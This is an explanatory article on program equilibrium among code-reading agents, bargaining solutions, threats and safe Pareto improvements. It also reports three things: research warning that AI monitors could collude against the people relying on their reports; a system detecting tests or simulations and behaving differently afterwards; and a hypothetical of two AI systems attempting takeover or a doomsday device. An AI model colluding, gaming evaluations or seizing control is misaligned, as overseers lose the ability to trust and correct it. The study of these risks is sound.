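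Oesterheld proves that the simulating program and DupocBot cooperate with each other. A proof that the simulating program cooperates would lead DupocBot to cooperate, and the simulating program would then cooperate too, either outright or by copying DupocBot's move. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. The program that cooperates only with copies of itself defects against both.

These programs are intuitively more robust than the copy-checker, but there is no standard definition of robustness. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld says that a game theorist at his conference poster found the lack of one strange. One difficulty is deciding how severely a program should punish an opponent that is slightly less cooperative than expected, such as one that defects 5% more often.

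### What can be an equilibrium

Many outcomes besides mutual cooperation are stable in program games. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for these games, a result that describes every payoff the players can get in equilibrium. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* states it in terms of each player's minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can hold a player to when it responds as well as it can. Any combination of payoffs that players can produce by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random, can occur in a program equilibrium as long as each player gets at least its minimax payoff.

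The proof uses programs that compare code. Each player submits a program that does its part in the agreed outcome if everyone else has submitted the agreed program. If one player has submitted something else, the others' programs hold that player to its minimax payoff, so nobody can gain by submitting a different program.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the minimax payoff is 1. Suppose Alice's program always cooperates with Bob's agreed program, and Bob's cooperates with hers only a third of the time. Alice gets 1 on average and Bob gets about 3.67. Alice can't do better by switching, because Bob's program would then always defect, so this lopsided arrangement is an equilibrium. Mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium, and mutual defection remains one. In Chicken, both drivers swerving becomes an equilibrium, but each driver's favourite outcome remains one too.

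Simulation-based programs can reach many of these outcomes, but two problems arise with three or more players. If a program simulates two others, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, so their number can grow without limit when ε is below one half. The programs also can't easily tell whom to punish. If Alice's simulation shows Bob defecting, Bob may have started it, or he may be punishing Carol. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* solves both problems by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. The programs can then simulate everyone at each earlier step and see who defected first. This lets them reach any feasible payoffs that give every player more than their minimax payoff. Simulation-based programs without a shared list can't achieve everything that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

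The folk theorem shows how much agents can achieve by reading each other's programs, but not which equilibrium they will reach. Suppose Bob submits a program that enforces his 3.67, while Alice submits one that enforces 3 for each of them. Neither program is paired with the one it was written to cooperate with, so both defect and each player gets 1. With proofs or simulations, the players don't have to agree on a program's exact wording, but they still have to agree on which outcome to aim for. This is easy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation is the obvious target, and much harder when each side prefers a different agreement.

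Program games also assume that neither player sees the other's program before submitting its own. If Bob can publish first and can't change his code afterwards, Alice can do no better than accept her 1, so the race to commit becomes a race to publish code.

### Why causal decision theory is enough

Causal decision theory (CDT) is enough to justify this kind of cooperation, unlike cooperation with an exact copy, which requires evidential or functional decision theory. A CDT agent compares what would happen if it submitted each program, and its choice can causally affect what the other program does because that program reads its code. If the other player submitted DupocBot, submitting DupocBot leads to mutual cooperation and a payoff of 3, while submitting an unconditional defector leads to mutual defection and a payoff of 1. If the other player submitted an unconditional defector, both choices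 give 1. A CDT agent choosing between these two programs against these opponents therefore has good reason to submit DupocBot.

Critch sees a problem for CDT once the programs are running. Suppose two DupocBots run on separate computers and print their answers at the same time. What one prints can't affect what the other prints, so each seems to have an incentive to print "defect". Critch replies that this reasoning is misplaced, because no program can defect against DupocBot and have DupocBot cooperate.

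The two arguments apply at different times. When the players choose their code, CDT recommends cooperative code. If a program used CDT to choose its answer at the last moment, it would treat the other program's answer as fixed and defect, and the other program could detect this by reading its code. So a CDT agent can get the benefits of program equilibrium if it can bind itself to a program, but it would not want that program to run CDT. Many defenders of CDT take the same position on Newcomb's problem, where they would turn themselves into one-boxers before the prediction if they could.

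### Checking the theory by machine

Even very simple programs can be hard to analyse, and Critch and colleagues pose ten open problems about them. Several require better mathematics, such as a more intuitive proof of Löb's theorem and a way to calculate how long each program's search must be. One is whether DupocBot could run on an ordinary computer with modern proof software. Another is when a population containing DupocBots would evolve to reward cooperation that others can easily verify. Another is to find a program that can handle a third action, more tempting and more harmful than defection, by trying for mutual cooperation first and mutual defection second. The rest concern what happens when particular programs meet, and whether PrudentBot can work with a limited search.

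The best known of the matches is DupocBot against CupodBot. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot would defect and CupodBot would cooperate. Symmetry supports this conjecture but doesn't prove it. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, which suggests that they do opposite things, and DupocBot must then be the one that defects because it can't be exploited. But the proof checker inside each program also mentions the two actions, and it may not treat them alike. A proof about cooperation might be slightly longer than the corresponding proof about defection, and so might not fit within the limit.

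Duclaux and colleagues closed this gap by specifying a formal system that treats the two actions identically. It has a symbol for each action and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Each symbol adds one to a proof's length. Swapping the two actions therefore turns any proof into another proof of the same length, so the argument from symmetry works. For every limit k, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. With the payoffs used here, DupocBot gets 4 and CupodBot gets 0.

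Duclaux and colleagues also made progress on three of the other problems. One concerns a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you will defect". If its search limit is large enough, this program defects against every opponent, although Critch and colleagues had written that it would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. If it finds a proof, it defects, and the sentence is then true because its first half is false. By Löb's theorem, the proof exists. DupocBot therefore defects against this program. Duclaux and colleagues also built a PrudentBot with a limited search, and they reduced a match between CupodBot and one of the conditional cooperators to a question about the lengths of proofs.

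All of these results are theorems that the proof checker Lean has verified. People designed the definitions and the overall structure, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean code in about two months. An AI agent also produced many of the proofs about how pairs of programs behave. Because Lean checks every step, it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proofs. A reader who wants to trust the results still has to check that the definitions mean what they should, and Duclaux and colleagues have reduced the number that need checking to ten.

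The proofs settle 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on an unsolved problem in logic. For example, one program defects only if it proves that its opponent is literally CupodBot. Against DupocBot it finds no such proof, so it cooperates. DupocBot cooperates in return if it can prove within k symbols that the other program will cooperate, and otherwise defects. To prove this, it must show that the other program's search, also limited to k symbols, will fail. Nobody knows whether so short a proof exists.

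### When agents see only part of the code

Real agents rarely have complete access to each other's code. They may be able to send each other test questions, or know only that they come from the same company. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a set of probabilities for which program it is facing. The probabilities favour programs that resemble the real opponent in behaviour or in code.

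Each program then follows a threshold rule. It works out which possible opponents it would cooperate with if it were sure of their identity, and it cooperates if their combined probability is at least α. A higher α makes a program more cautious. Transparency is the share of a program's initial uncertainty about its opponent that the information removes on average. It runs from 0, where the program learns nothing, to 1, where it learns exactly which program it faces.

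They tested this with eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector. At each level of caution, there was a level of transparency below which full cooperation was never an equilibrium and above which it always was:

| Caution α | Transparency needed, similar behaviour | Transparency needed, similar code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
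| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With eight equally likely opponents and a transparency of 0.48, a program is about as uncertain which one it faces as it would be with three equally likely opponents and no transparency. So at a caution of 0.8, information about behaviour can sustain full cooperation even when programs are far from certain whom they face, but programs that require certainty need full transparency.

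They also simulated populations in which programs that earned more than average became more common. Above the threshold, every population ended up fully cooperative. Below it, populations nearly always ended in mutual defection, although in a few narrow ranges they kept cycling among programs. With full transparency, all 1,000 populations reached full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in every one. It usually shared the population with unconditional cooperators, which did just as well once no program remained that would exploit them.

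These results are clear for the eight programs tested, but they depend on some choices. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency, so the support for cooperation comes from the simulations rather than from the equilibria alone. When Duclaux and colleagues added two programs designed to defect against DupocBot or CupodBot and cooperate with everyone else, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation at full transparency. They also had to assume an answer to the unsolved problem about proof lengths. Under the opposite answer, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold. In general, more information need not increase cooperation, because it changes what every program does as well as what it can detect.

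Duclaux and colleagues think this cooperation could be dangerous. Some methods for keeping AI systems safe depend on one system criticizing or reporting another. If each system gains by reporting the other, but both do better when neither reports, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and mutual cooperation means colluding against the people who rely on their reports. The thresholds in the table apply to this collusion too, so those people would want to keep transparency below them. Levine also warns that transparent agents could collude in ways that people can't detect.

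### Whether real agents can be read

The theorems assume that each program receives the other's true code and can draw conclusions from it. Some real arrangements come close. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld imagines a charity that uses an AI system to decide how much to give to other charities, and publishes the system's code so that they can respond to it. The charity could instead keep the code secret, and then none of these equilibria would be available. If it does publish code, the other charities need a way to check that it actually runs that code.

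Critch and colleagues suggest that human institutions could do something similar. Each institution would inspect the other's rules, culture and staff, and adopt a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will. The two could then sign a non-binding statement predicting that they will cooperate. The statement would come true without enforcement because both institutions can read it and see why the other will act on it.

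Understanding the code may be harder than obtaining it. For the proofs to work, an agent must be able to represent computations, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and reason about how much effort those derivations take. Critch and colleagues expect highly general reasoners to have these abilities. But an agent can have them and still be unable to prove anything useful about its opponent. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* warns that proving what a large neural network will do may be difficult or impossible. Without such a proof, DupocBot would defect even against a network that was going to cooperate.

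Agents may not need to be certain of each other's cooperation. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DupocBot that looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q itself. When two of these programs meet, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, or at least 90% if q is 0.95. Each program still has to find a proof, though of a weaker claim.

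Simulation doesn't require proofs, which makes it more promising for neural networks. An agent must still be able to run a faithful copy of the other, and the copy must not know that it is in a simulation. In the formal game it can't tell, because it receives the same input as the real program. In practice, a system might detect the simulation, cooperate in it and defect afterwards.

Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this point. Suppose each player can always replace its program with another that looks the same to its opponent but takes whatever action the player wants. Then, if neither player randomizes over programs, reading code adds no equilibrium outcomes to those of the original game, so both players still defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Testing an AI system by watching its answers to sample questions has the same weakness if the system can distinguish the tests from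 real use. How much two agents can gain by inspecting each other therefore depends on whether they can hide a change in what they will do.

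## Bargaining when ideas of fairness differ

Programs that can read each other's code can still fail to reach an agreement when they prefer different ones. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) imagine two people whose AI assistants negotiate the time of a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is the reverse, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, the meeting doesn't happen and both people get 0. Suppose each person thinks the other will probably submit a program that asks for its owner's favourite slot but gives way to a program that always insists on its own owner's favourite. Each then expects to do best by submitting a program that always insists, so the assistants choose different slots and the meeting doesn't happen.

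In a bargaining problem, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the parties have no single agreement to aim for. Fairness can provide one if the problem looks the same from both sides. Stastny and colleagues observe that every impartial standard then recommends giving each side an equal chance, for example by tossing a coin between slots 1 and 2. When the two sides' positions differ, impartial standards can disagree.

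### Two standards and one problem

Suppose Alice and Bob can agree on any pair of payoffs in the region with corners (0, 0), (0, 100), (50, 100) and (100, 0), where Alice's payoff comes first. Alice can get up to 50 without reducing the most Bob can get, but each further unit for her reduces it by 2. If they don't agree, both get 0.

The Nash solution picks the agreement with the largest product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. From 50 upwards, giving Alice x leaves Bob 200 − 2x, and the product x × (200 − 2x) is largest when x is 50. Alice therefore gets 50 and Bob gets 100. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proved that only this rule satisfies four axioms:

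- **Efficiency:** no Pareto improvement on the agreement is available.
- **Symmetry:** if the problem looks the same from both sides, the parties get the same.
- **Scale invariance:** the agreement doesn't depend on the units or the zero point used to measure each party's utility.
- **Contraction independence:** if the parties would choose an agreement from a larger set, they still choose it after some of the other options disappear.

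Scale invariance matters because utilities only represent preferences. Alice's preferences stay the same if all her utilities are tripled, but a rule that maximizes the total payoff would then give her everything she could get and leave Bob with nothing.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, kept the first three axioms and replaced contraction independence with individual monotonicity. Under this axiom, new options never hurt a party if they leave the other party's best possible payoff unchanged. The four axioms lead to a different solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for and makes that fraction as large as possible. Alice and Bob could each hope for 100, so they get equal payoffs. Solving x = 200 − 2x gives about 67 each.

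Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, proves both results in the general case, and the same steps work for Alice and Bob.

We can reach Nash's answer by first supposing that Bob could get as much as 200, so that the region is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (100, 0) and (0, 200). If we measure Bob's payoff in units twice as large, the triangle is symmetric, and each party gets 50, which for Bob is 100 in the original units. If we then remove every agreement that gives Bob more than 100, (50, 100) is still available, so by contraction independence they still choose it.

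The derivation of Kalai and Smorodinsky's answer starts with a smaller region whose outer corners are (0, 100), (67, 67) and (100, 0). This region is symmetric, so each party gets 67. Adding the missing agreements, including (50, 100), leaves each party's best possible payoff at 100, so by individual monotonicity neither may get less than 67. No agreement gives one party more than 67 without giving the other less, so each still gets 67.

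The derivation of each rule also gives a reason to object to the other. Under Nash's rule, adding new options cuts Alice's payoff from 67 to 50. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, removing options that nobody was going to choose cuts Bob's payoff from 100 to 67. Both theorems are beyond dispute, but which of these results is worse is a normative question that they don't settle.

Alice gets more under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, and Bob gets more under Nash's. Suppose each insists on the rule that favours them. Alice asks for 67 and Bob asks for 100, but if Alice gets 67, Bob can get at most 67. They reach no deal and both get 0, even though each asked only for what is fair by a respectable standard. Either rule would have given both of them at least 50.

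### Threats that change the disagreement point

Both rules measure gains from the disagreement point, so a party can profit by making failure worse for the other side. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100 units, and they would get a and b if they failed to agree. Under Nash's rule, Alice's share is

50 + (a − b)/2.

If failure leaves both with 0, she gets 50. If she prepares an attack that would instead leave her with −5 and Bob with −25, she gets 60. She never has to carry it out, provided Bob believes she would.

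In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended the earlier theory to cases where threats matter. Alice looks for the threat that maximizes her payoff minus Bob's, and Bob looks for the one that minimizes it. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* describes the same feature in a solution for larger groups, where each coalition tries to maximize its own utility minus that of everyone else. *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games* also treats threats as a normal part of bargaining. Every group chooses a joint threat, and a formula derived from two axioms determines the settlement from these threats.

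Agents that expect others to bargain by such rules have an incentive to develop ways of hurting each other. Threat-resistant solutions are meant to remove this incentive. In a simple test, Alice is given a button that destroys some of Bob's payoff and does nothing for her, and a solution passes if the settlement stays the same. One way to pass is to base the disagreement point on what each party would do if it cared only about its own payoff and could not influence the bargain. Alice would then not spend 5 to hurt Bob, so the disagreement point would give both 0 and they would split the units evenly.

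Separating threats from ordinary refusals to trade is harder. Suppose a baker has already baked a loaf, and only one customer wants it. The baker gains nothing by throwing it away, so under this approach his refusal to sell looks like a threat, and the customer should get the loaf for almost nothing. A baker who foresees this won't bake. If they had bargained before he baked, refusing would have saved him flour and work, and he could have asked for a reasonable price. Kıbrıs notes a related criticism of the standard theory, which requires two negotiations with the same possible payoffs to have the same outcome, even if they differ in other ways. Parties who disagree about fairness may therefore also disagree about what counts as a threat.

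A party can also gain by misrepresenting its preferences. In Kıbrıs's example, the European Union negotiates with a candidate country over a tariff between 0 and 1, which the candidate wants to be high. If neither side minds risk, Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule both set the tariff at 0.5. If the candidate is more cautious, with a utility equal to the square root of the tariff, the tariff falls to 0.33 under Nash's rule and 0.38 under the other, so the candidate has a reason to hide its caution.

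### Refusing just often enough

Stuart Armstrong proved that no bargaining solution can always be efficient and also give parties no reason to lie about their preferences. In response, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested giving up a little efficiency. His *Ultimatum Game* (2016) explains the idea with a game in which a proposer offers a split of $10, and the responder either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. A responder that accepts any offer will get very low offers from anyone who can predict this, but one that refuses every offer below its idea of a fair share will often end up with nothing, even against someone whose idea of fairness differs by a cent.

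Yudkowsky's responder accepts any offer that it considers fair or better, and accepts an unfair offer with a probability just low enough to make it unprofitable. In a division of 100 units where the responder considers 50 fair, and the proposer wants to keep k, it accepts with a probability slightly under 50/k. For a proposer that keeps 60, this is slightly under 5/6, the figure that *Probabilistic Negotiation* also gives for a 6–4 split. The proposer then expects slightly less than 60 × 5/6 = 50, so it can't gain by asking for more than half. (Mikhail Samin's rule for Chicken, under which a driver swerves 97% of the time, uses the same idea.)

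The rule is meant to make greed unprofitable, but it also has a cost when nobody is being greedy. Suppose the proposer sincerely believes that keeping k is fair, and the responder sincerely believes in an even split. With the acceptance probability at its upper limit of 50/k, the averages are:

| Proposer keeps | Chance of a deal | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Units lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
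| 60 | 83% | 50 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| 75 | 67% | 50 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| 90 | 56% | 50 | 5.6 | 44.4 |

When the proposer asks for 60, the two agents lose a sixth of the units on average, whereas they would lose all of them if the responder always refused. The proposer has little selfish reason to reconsider, because it expects nearly 50 whether it asks for 60 or for half. Two sincere agents could therefore go on losing a sixth of their deals indefinitely.

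For Alice and Bob, the result depends on who makes the offer. If Bob proposes Nash's (50, 100), Alice thinks his fair payoff is 67, so she accepts with a probability just under 2/3. On average, she gets about 33 and he gets about 67. If Alice proposes 67 each, Bob thinks her fair payoff is 50, so he accepts with a probability just under 3/4, and each gets about 50 on average. Both results are much better than 0, but in each case the person responding to the offer gets less than they would under either standard.

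Yudkowsky earlier suggested a version without chance in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Each party lists the agreements it would accept, starting with the one it considers fair. Each later entry is worse for both parties, but especially for the one making the list. With that party's payoff first, a list might run (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98). If the two lists meet, the parties settle there. Neither gains by skewing its idea of fairness, because every later entry on the other's list gives it less than the first. *Cooperative Oracles* generalizes this by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

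Armstrong replied that the parties could waste less if each got what the other considers its fair share. Alice would get 50 and Bob 67, which is at least as good for both of them as either result with random refusals. But a party's idea of fairness would then affect only the other's payoff, so Alice could announce a standard that gives Bob almost nothing without lowering her own payoff. One commenter argued that even a small penalty for unfairness would deter such agents.

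None of these proposals defines which agreement is fair. The earlier post assumes that each party has a "magical" solution to that problem, partly because there is no common scale for comparing two agents' utilities.

Random refusal can also fail if some responders are too trusting. Suppose agents that follow the rule accept with probability 70% when the proposer keeps 70, so the proposer expects 49. More trusting agents accept with probability 90%, so with them the proposer expects 63. If more than one responder in 14 is trusting, the proposer gets more than 50 on average by keeping 70. To prevent this, the other responders would have to refuse more often, and more sincere disagreements would then end without a deal.

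People seem to refuse more often than the rule requires. In one experiment that *Ultimatum Game* cites, responders accepted 96% of $5 offers, 79% of $4 offers and 45% of $3 offers, while the rule would have allowed them to accept about 71% of the $3 offers. A proposer would have averaged $4.80, $4.74 and $3.15 from these offers, respectively. People are also far more willing to accept $2 when they know that the proposer wasn't allowed to offer more, so they are responding to the proposer's choice as well as the amount.

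### Will advanced agents share a standard?

One reason to expect convergence is that some negotiating procedures favor a particular standard. In the alternating-offers game, two players take turns proposing how to divide something, and delay makes any agreement worth less to both. Kıbrıs describes a result in which the outcome approaches the Nash solution as the players become more patient. This happens even if neither player believes the Nash solution is fair.

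*The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (1986), by Eric van Damme, describes a procedure for parties who disagree about which bargaining rule is fair. Each party declares a rule. If the rules conflict, the parties discard every agreement that gives someone more than their own rule would, then apply both rules to the agreements that remain. They repeat this until the rules no longer conflict.

If Alice declares Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule and Bob declares Nash's, Alice first asks for 67. They then discard the agreements that give her more than that. Because the most she can get is now 67, her own rule gives her only 57. In the next rounds it gives her 53 and then 52, and her demand approaches 50, which is what Nash's rule would give her, even though she applies her own rule throughout. Bob asks for 100 in every round. Van Damme proved that, within a large class of rules, only Nash's is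 an equilibrium for every bargaining problem.

This result depends on the procedure for resolving conflicts, which the parties would have to agree on first. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* finds undesirable properties in van Damme's procedure and a similar one. *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, 2014) analyses a procedure in which players can revise their claims or make a final offer. It leads to the Nash solution if players can't revise their claims, and to Kalai and Smorodinsky's if they can revise them freely. Alice would therefore want a procedure that allows revisions, and Bob one that doesn't.

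A second reason to expect convergence is that agents benefit from choosing the standard they expect others to choose, known as a Schelling point. If everyone refuses unfair offers just often enough, an agent can't gain by claiming more than others consider its fair share, or by settling for less. Impartiality also rules out many claims. In an example from Stastny and colleagues, the choice is between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), and no impartial standard favours the second.

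But these incentives work only on agents that take part. DiGiovanni imagines an AI that is confident its opponent will back down and wouldn't mind a conflict much. If the AI agreed to negotiate by moving down two lists, an initial failure to agree would do less harm, so its opponent might ask for more. The AI therefore refuses. The opponent could promise not to ask for more, but it would have to prove how it would have behaved if the AI had refused. An agent that expects others to yield has the same reason to lock in a demand early.

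Agents that share a standard of fairness can still disagree about facts. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two nations that build an AI system to act for both. They might think it fair for the system to give their interests equal weight forever. Critch proves that fixed weights are generally inefficient if the nations have different beliefs. An efficient system judges each nation's interests by that nation's own beliefs, and over time gives more weight to the nation whose beliefs better predict what the system observes. If they start with equal weights, and the system observes something that one nation thought 80% likely and the other 20%, the weights become 80% and 20%. Both nations can welcome this arrangement beforehand, since each expects its own beliefs to predict better, but the one that turns out to be wrong may no longer find it fair.

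Stastny and colleagues tested how small learning programs that had been trained separately played simple repeated games with each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and a similar game, they usually cooperated. In asymmetric bargaining games, they did slightly worse than programs trained together if both had learned the same standard of fairness, and much worse if they had learned different ones. Some programs punished a partner for following a different standard, as if it had cheated.

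The researchers then gave each program a set of acceptable standards. A program that detected its partner following a different standard would pick again from its own set and punish only real cheating. Coordination failed only when the two sets had no standard in common. But a program that accepted two standards ended up following whichever one a less flexible partner used. Developers who expect their systems to meet inflexible partners therefore have a reason to make their own systems less flexible, even though two such systems are more likely to fail to agree.

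## Making failed bargaining less costly

Agents with different ideas of fairness may still agree that a failed negotiation should do as little damage as possible. If two countries would go to war over a border they couldn't agree on, they could tell their negotiators to bargain exactly as before, but to settle any failure with a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning as it would have in the war. Neither country would have to change its view of where the border belongs. DiGiovanni describes a variant in which the parties simulate the war and honour the result, and mentions single combat as a historical precedent.

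Making conflict milder isn't enough, because agents may then risk it more often. Take the version of the 100-unit demand game in which each agent either waits or locks in a demand d above 50, and a clash of demands also destroys 50 units that each agent already had. Suppose the agents find a way to avoid this extra destruction, so that a clash leaves each with 0 instead of −50. On average, each agent gets:

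| Demand d | Destructive clash | Milder clash, same behaviour | Milder clash, adjusted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 49 | 49.5 | 48 |
| 75 | 43.8 | 46.9 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 34 | 42 | 18 |

At d = 60, when clashes are destructive, each agent locks in its demand 10% of the time. If clashes become milder and the agents keep to 10%, both gain. If they adjust to the milder clashes, they lock in 20% of the time and end up worse off than before. So the agents need to make clashes milder but keep bargaining as if they were still destructive.

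### Safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Let p be a list of strategies, one for each agent, and let Uᵢ(p) be agent i's payoff when they all follow it. A transformation f replaces p with a new list, f(p). It is an SPI for a class P of such lists if

Uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ Uᵢ(p) for every agent i and every p in P.

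DiGiovanni and colleagues also require at least one agent to do strictly better for some p, since otherwise changing nothing would count.

An SPI is called "safe" because this holds for every p in the class. Agents can accept an SPI without predicting how their negotiations would have gone or agreeing on what a fair result would have been. In the demand game, replacing −50 with 0 whenever two demands clash, and changing nothing else, is an SPI for every combination of waiting and locking in.

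The idea began with a narrower proposal called a surrogate goal. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a blog post the next year. The general theory came later, in Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022). Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, leave a dispute to expert delegates. Even brilliant delegates may fail to settle on the same equilibrium, so war remains possible. But the countries can see each other's instructions, so they can tell the delegates to play a game with different payoffs. The new game is an SPI if both countries do at least as well as they would have done in the original game, however the delegates approach such games. (The proof that a particular game qualifies does need some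 mild assumptions about the delegates.)

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a goal added to an agent to draw threats away from what its principal really cares about. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) describe the idea and test it on language models in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. In their example, Bob lets an AI agent run part of his business, and Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless Bob leaves a local market. Bob has instructed his agent to care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing her from spending it on the ads. Alice can therefore threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses $100 and Bob's business is unharmed.

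Alice loses nothing by switching. If Bob's departure is worth m dollars to her and the agent gives in with probability g, either threat is worth

g × m − (1 − g) × 100.

Suppose m is 300, g is 60%, and the ads would cost Bob $500. Either threat is then worth $140 to Alice. Bob leaves the market 60% of the time in both cases, but if Alice threatens to burn money instead of running the ads, he avoids an average loss of $200.

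The agent has to give in to both threats equally often. If it gave in to the money-burning threat only 50% of the time, that threat would be worth $100 to Alice, and she would go back to threatening to run ads. If it gave in 70% of the time, the threat would be worth $180. Alice would use it, but Bob would lose the market more often, and other people might start threatening him too.

If the agent responds identically to both kinds of threat, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Bob could make his agent less willing to give in to the original kind, but this would backfire if Alice ignored the surrogate goal, perhaps through incompetence, and ran the ads when the agent refused. DiGiovanni instead suggests a small discount. For example, the agent could respond to a threat to burn $100 as it would to a threat to spend $101 on ads. Alice then gets the same chance of success for a dollar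 less. If she doubts that the agent will respond this way, a larger discount can compensate her for the risk.

Her doubts would be reasonable, because once Alice has switched to the harmless threat, Bob would gain by making his agent refuse it every time. This resembles the temptation to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem after the predictor has filled them. If Alice expects Bob to give in to the temptation, she will threaten him with ads instead, so he has to bind himself to resist it.

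The method also works only if Alice has no independent interest in the harm she threatens. If the ads would win her new customers, burning $100 would cost her more than running them, and the agent would need to offer her a larger discount. But if she threatens the ads only to influence Bob, a surrogate goal has two advantages over other responses. It doesn't hurt Alice, as a commitment never to give in would, and it doesn't require Bob to estimate how much she could have got from him by threats, as offering to pay her to leave him alone would.

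### Renegotiation programs

Agents that can read each other's code can also change what happens after their demands clash. In the construction by DiGiovanni and colleagues, each player starts with a default program, which is the one it would otherwise have submitted, and wraps it in a renegotiation program:

```
if the other program is also a renegotiation program:
    result = what our two default programs would do against each other
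    if we both propose the same replacement for result:
        play my part of the replacement
    else:
        play my part of result
else:
    do what my default program does against the other program
```

A proposed replacement must leave both players at least as well off as the original result.

In DiGiovanni's example, two AI systems are negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. If they don't agree, each will try to seize control. System A's default program always demands a 50% share for its own values. System B's default program demands 80% and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so A refuses and B triggers the device.

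With renegotiation, A still demands 50% and B still demands 80%. When the demands clash, both programs propose that each side attempt a takeover without any doomsday device, and they carry this out because their proposals match. One side may not survive, but both prefer this outcome to the doomsday device. Neither has lowered its demand. Against a program that doesn't renegotiate, B still demands 80% and triggers the device if refused, so it keeps whatever bargaining power the device gave it.

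### What agents gain by renegotiating

The code directly implies that renegotiation is an SPI when both players use it with the same proposals. DiGiovanni and colleagues also ask whether a player would choose renegotiation, given its beliefs about what the other player will submit. Those beliefs may be wrong, as they usually are when bargaining fails, so the proofs don't assume that the players reach a Nash equilibrium.

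Suppose a player is deciding whether to wrap a program in renegotiation. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, or proposes a different replacement, the wrapped program acts as the original would have. If the proposals match, the player does at least as well as before. So wrapping never leaves the player worse off, provided the other program doesn't punish it, for instance by demanding more of any program willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players are certain this won't happen, and that a player who expects the same payoff either way chooses to renegotiate.

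The parties still have to agree on a replacement. In the scheduling game from the previous section, the first person likes slot 1 best, the second likes slot 2 best, and slot 3 is worth only 1 to each. Any of the three would be a Pareto improvement on missing the meeting, but each person would rather propose their own favourite, so the original bargaining problem recurs as a choice among SPIs.

DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of this problem by letting each program propose a set of replacement outcomes. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. Suppose the first person would accept only slot 1 and the second only slot 2. If the first person adds slot 3 to their set, the second gains nothing by turning down slot 1, because slots 1 and 3 both give them a payoff of 1. The same is true the other way round, so both can safely add slot 3, and they meet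 then.

More generally, each player can find the efficient outcome that is worst for it. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, players always do at least as well by their own judgment if they are willing to renegotiate up to the payoffs from these outcomes, and that no player then gets less than its payoff in that outcome. In bargaining terms, nobody ends up worse off than if they had conceded fully to the others. The paper describes this minimum payoff as that of each player's least preferred trade.

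The guarantee is worth more when conflict is more destructive. In the demand game, an agent that concedes fully gets none of the 100 units. If agents that clash lose only those units, they also get 0, so the guarantee adds nothing. If a clash also destroys 50 units that each agent already had, the guarantee protects those 50 units.

A more generous offer could be risky. Suppose the first person also proposed tossing a coin between slots 1 and 2, which would be worth 2 to each on average. The second person could then get 2 instead of 1 by refusing slot 1, so the first person might lose the chance of their favourite slot. The agents still have to bargain over any improvement on the floor, and DiGiovanni and colleagues show that they can reasonably fail to reach one, given what they believe about each other.

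Adding even slot 3 can leave the first person worse off if their program offers it to everyone. The second person might have accepted something better for the first, but the rule that picks from the overlap might choose slot 3 instead. Each program's set therefore has to depend on the other program and include the floor only where the result would otherwise have been worse.

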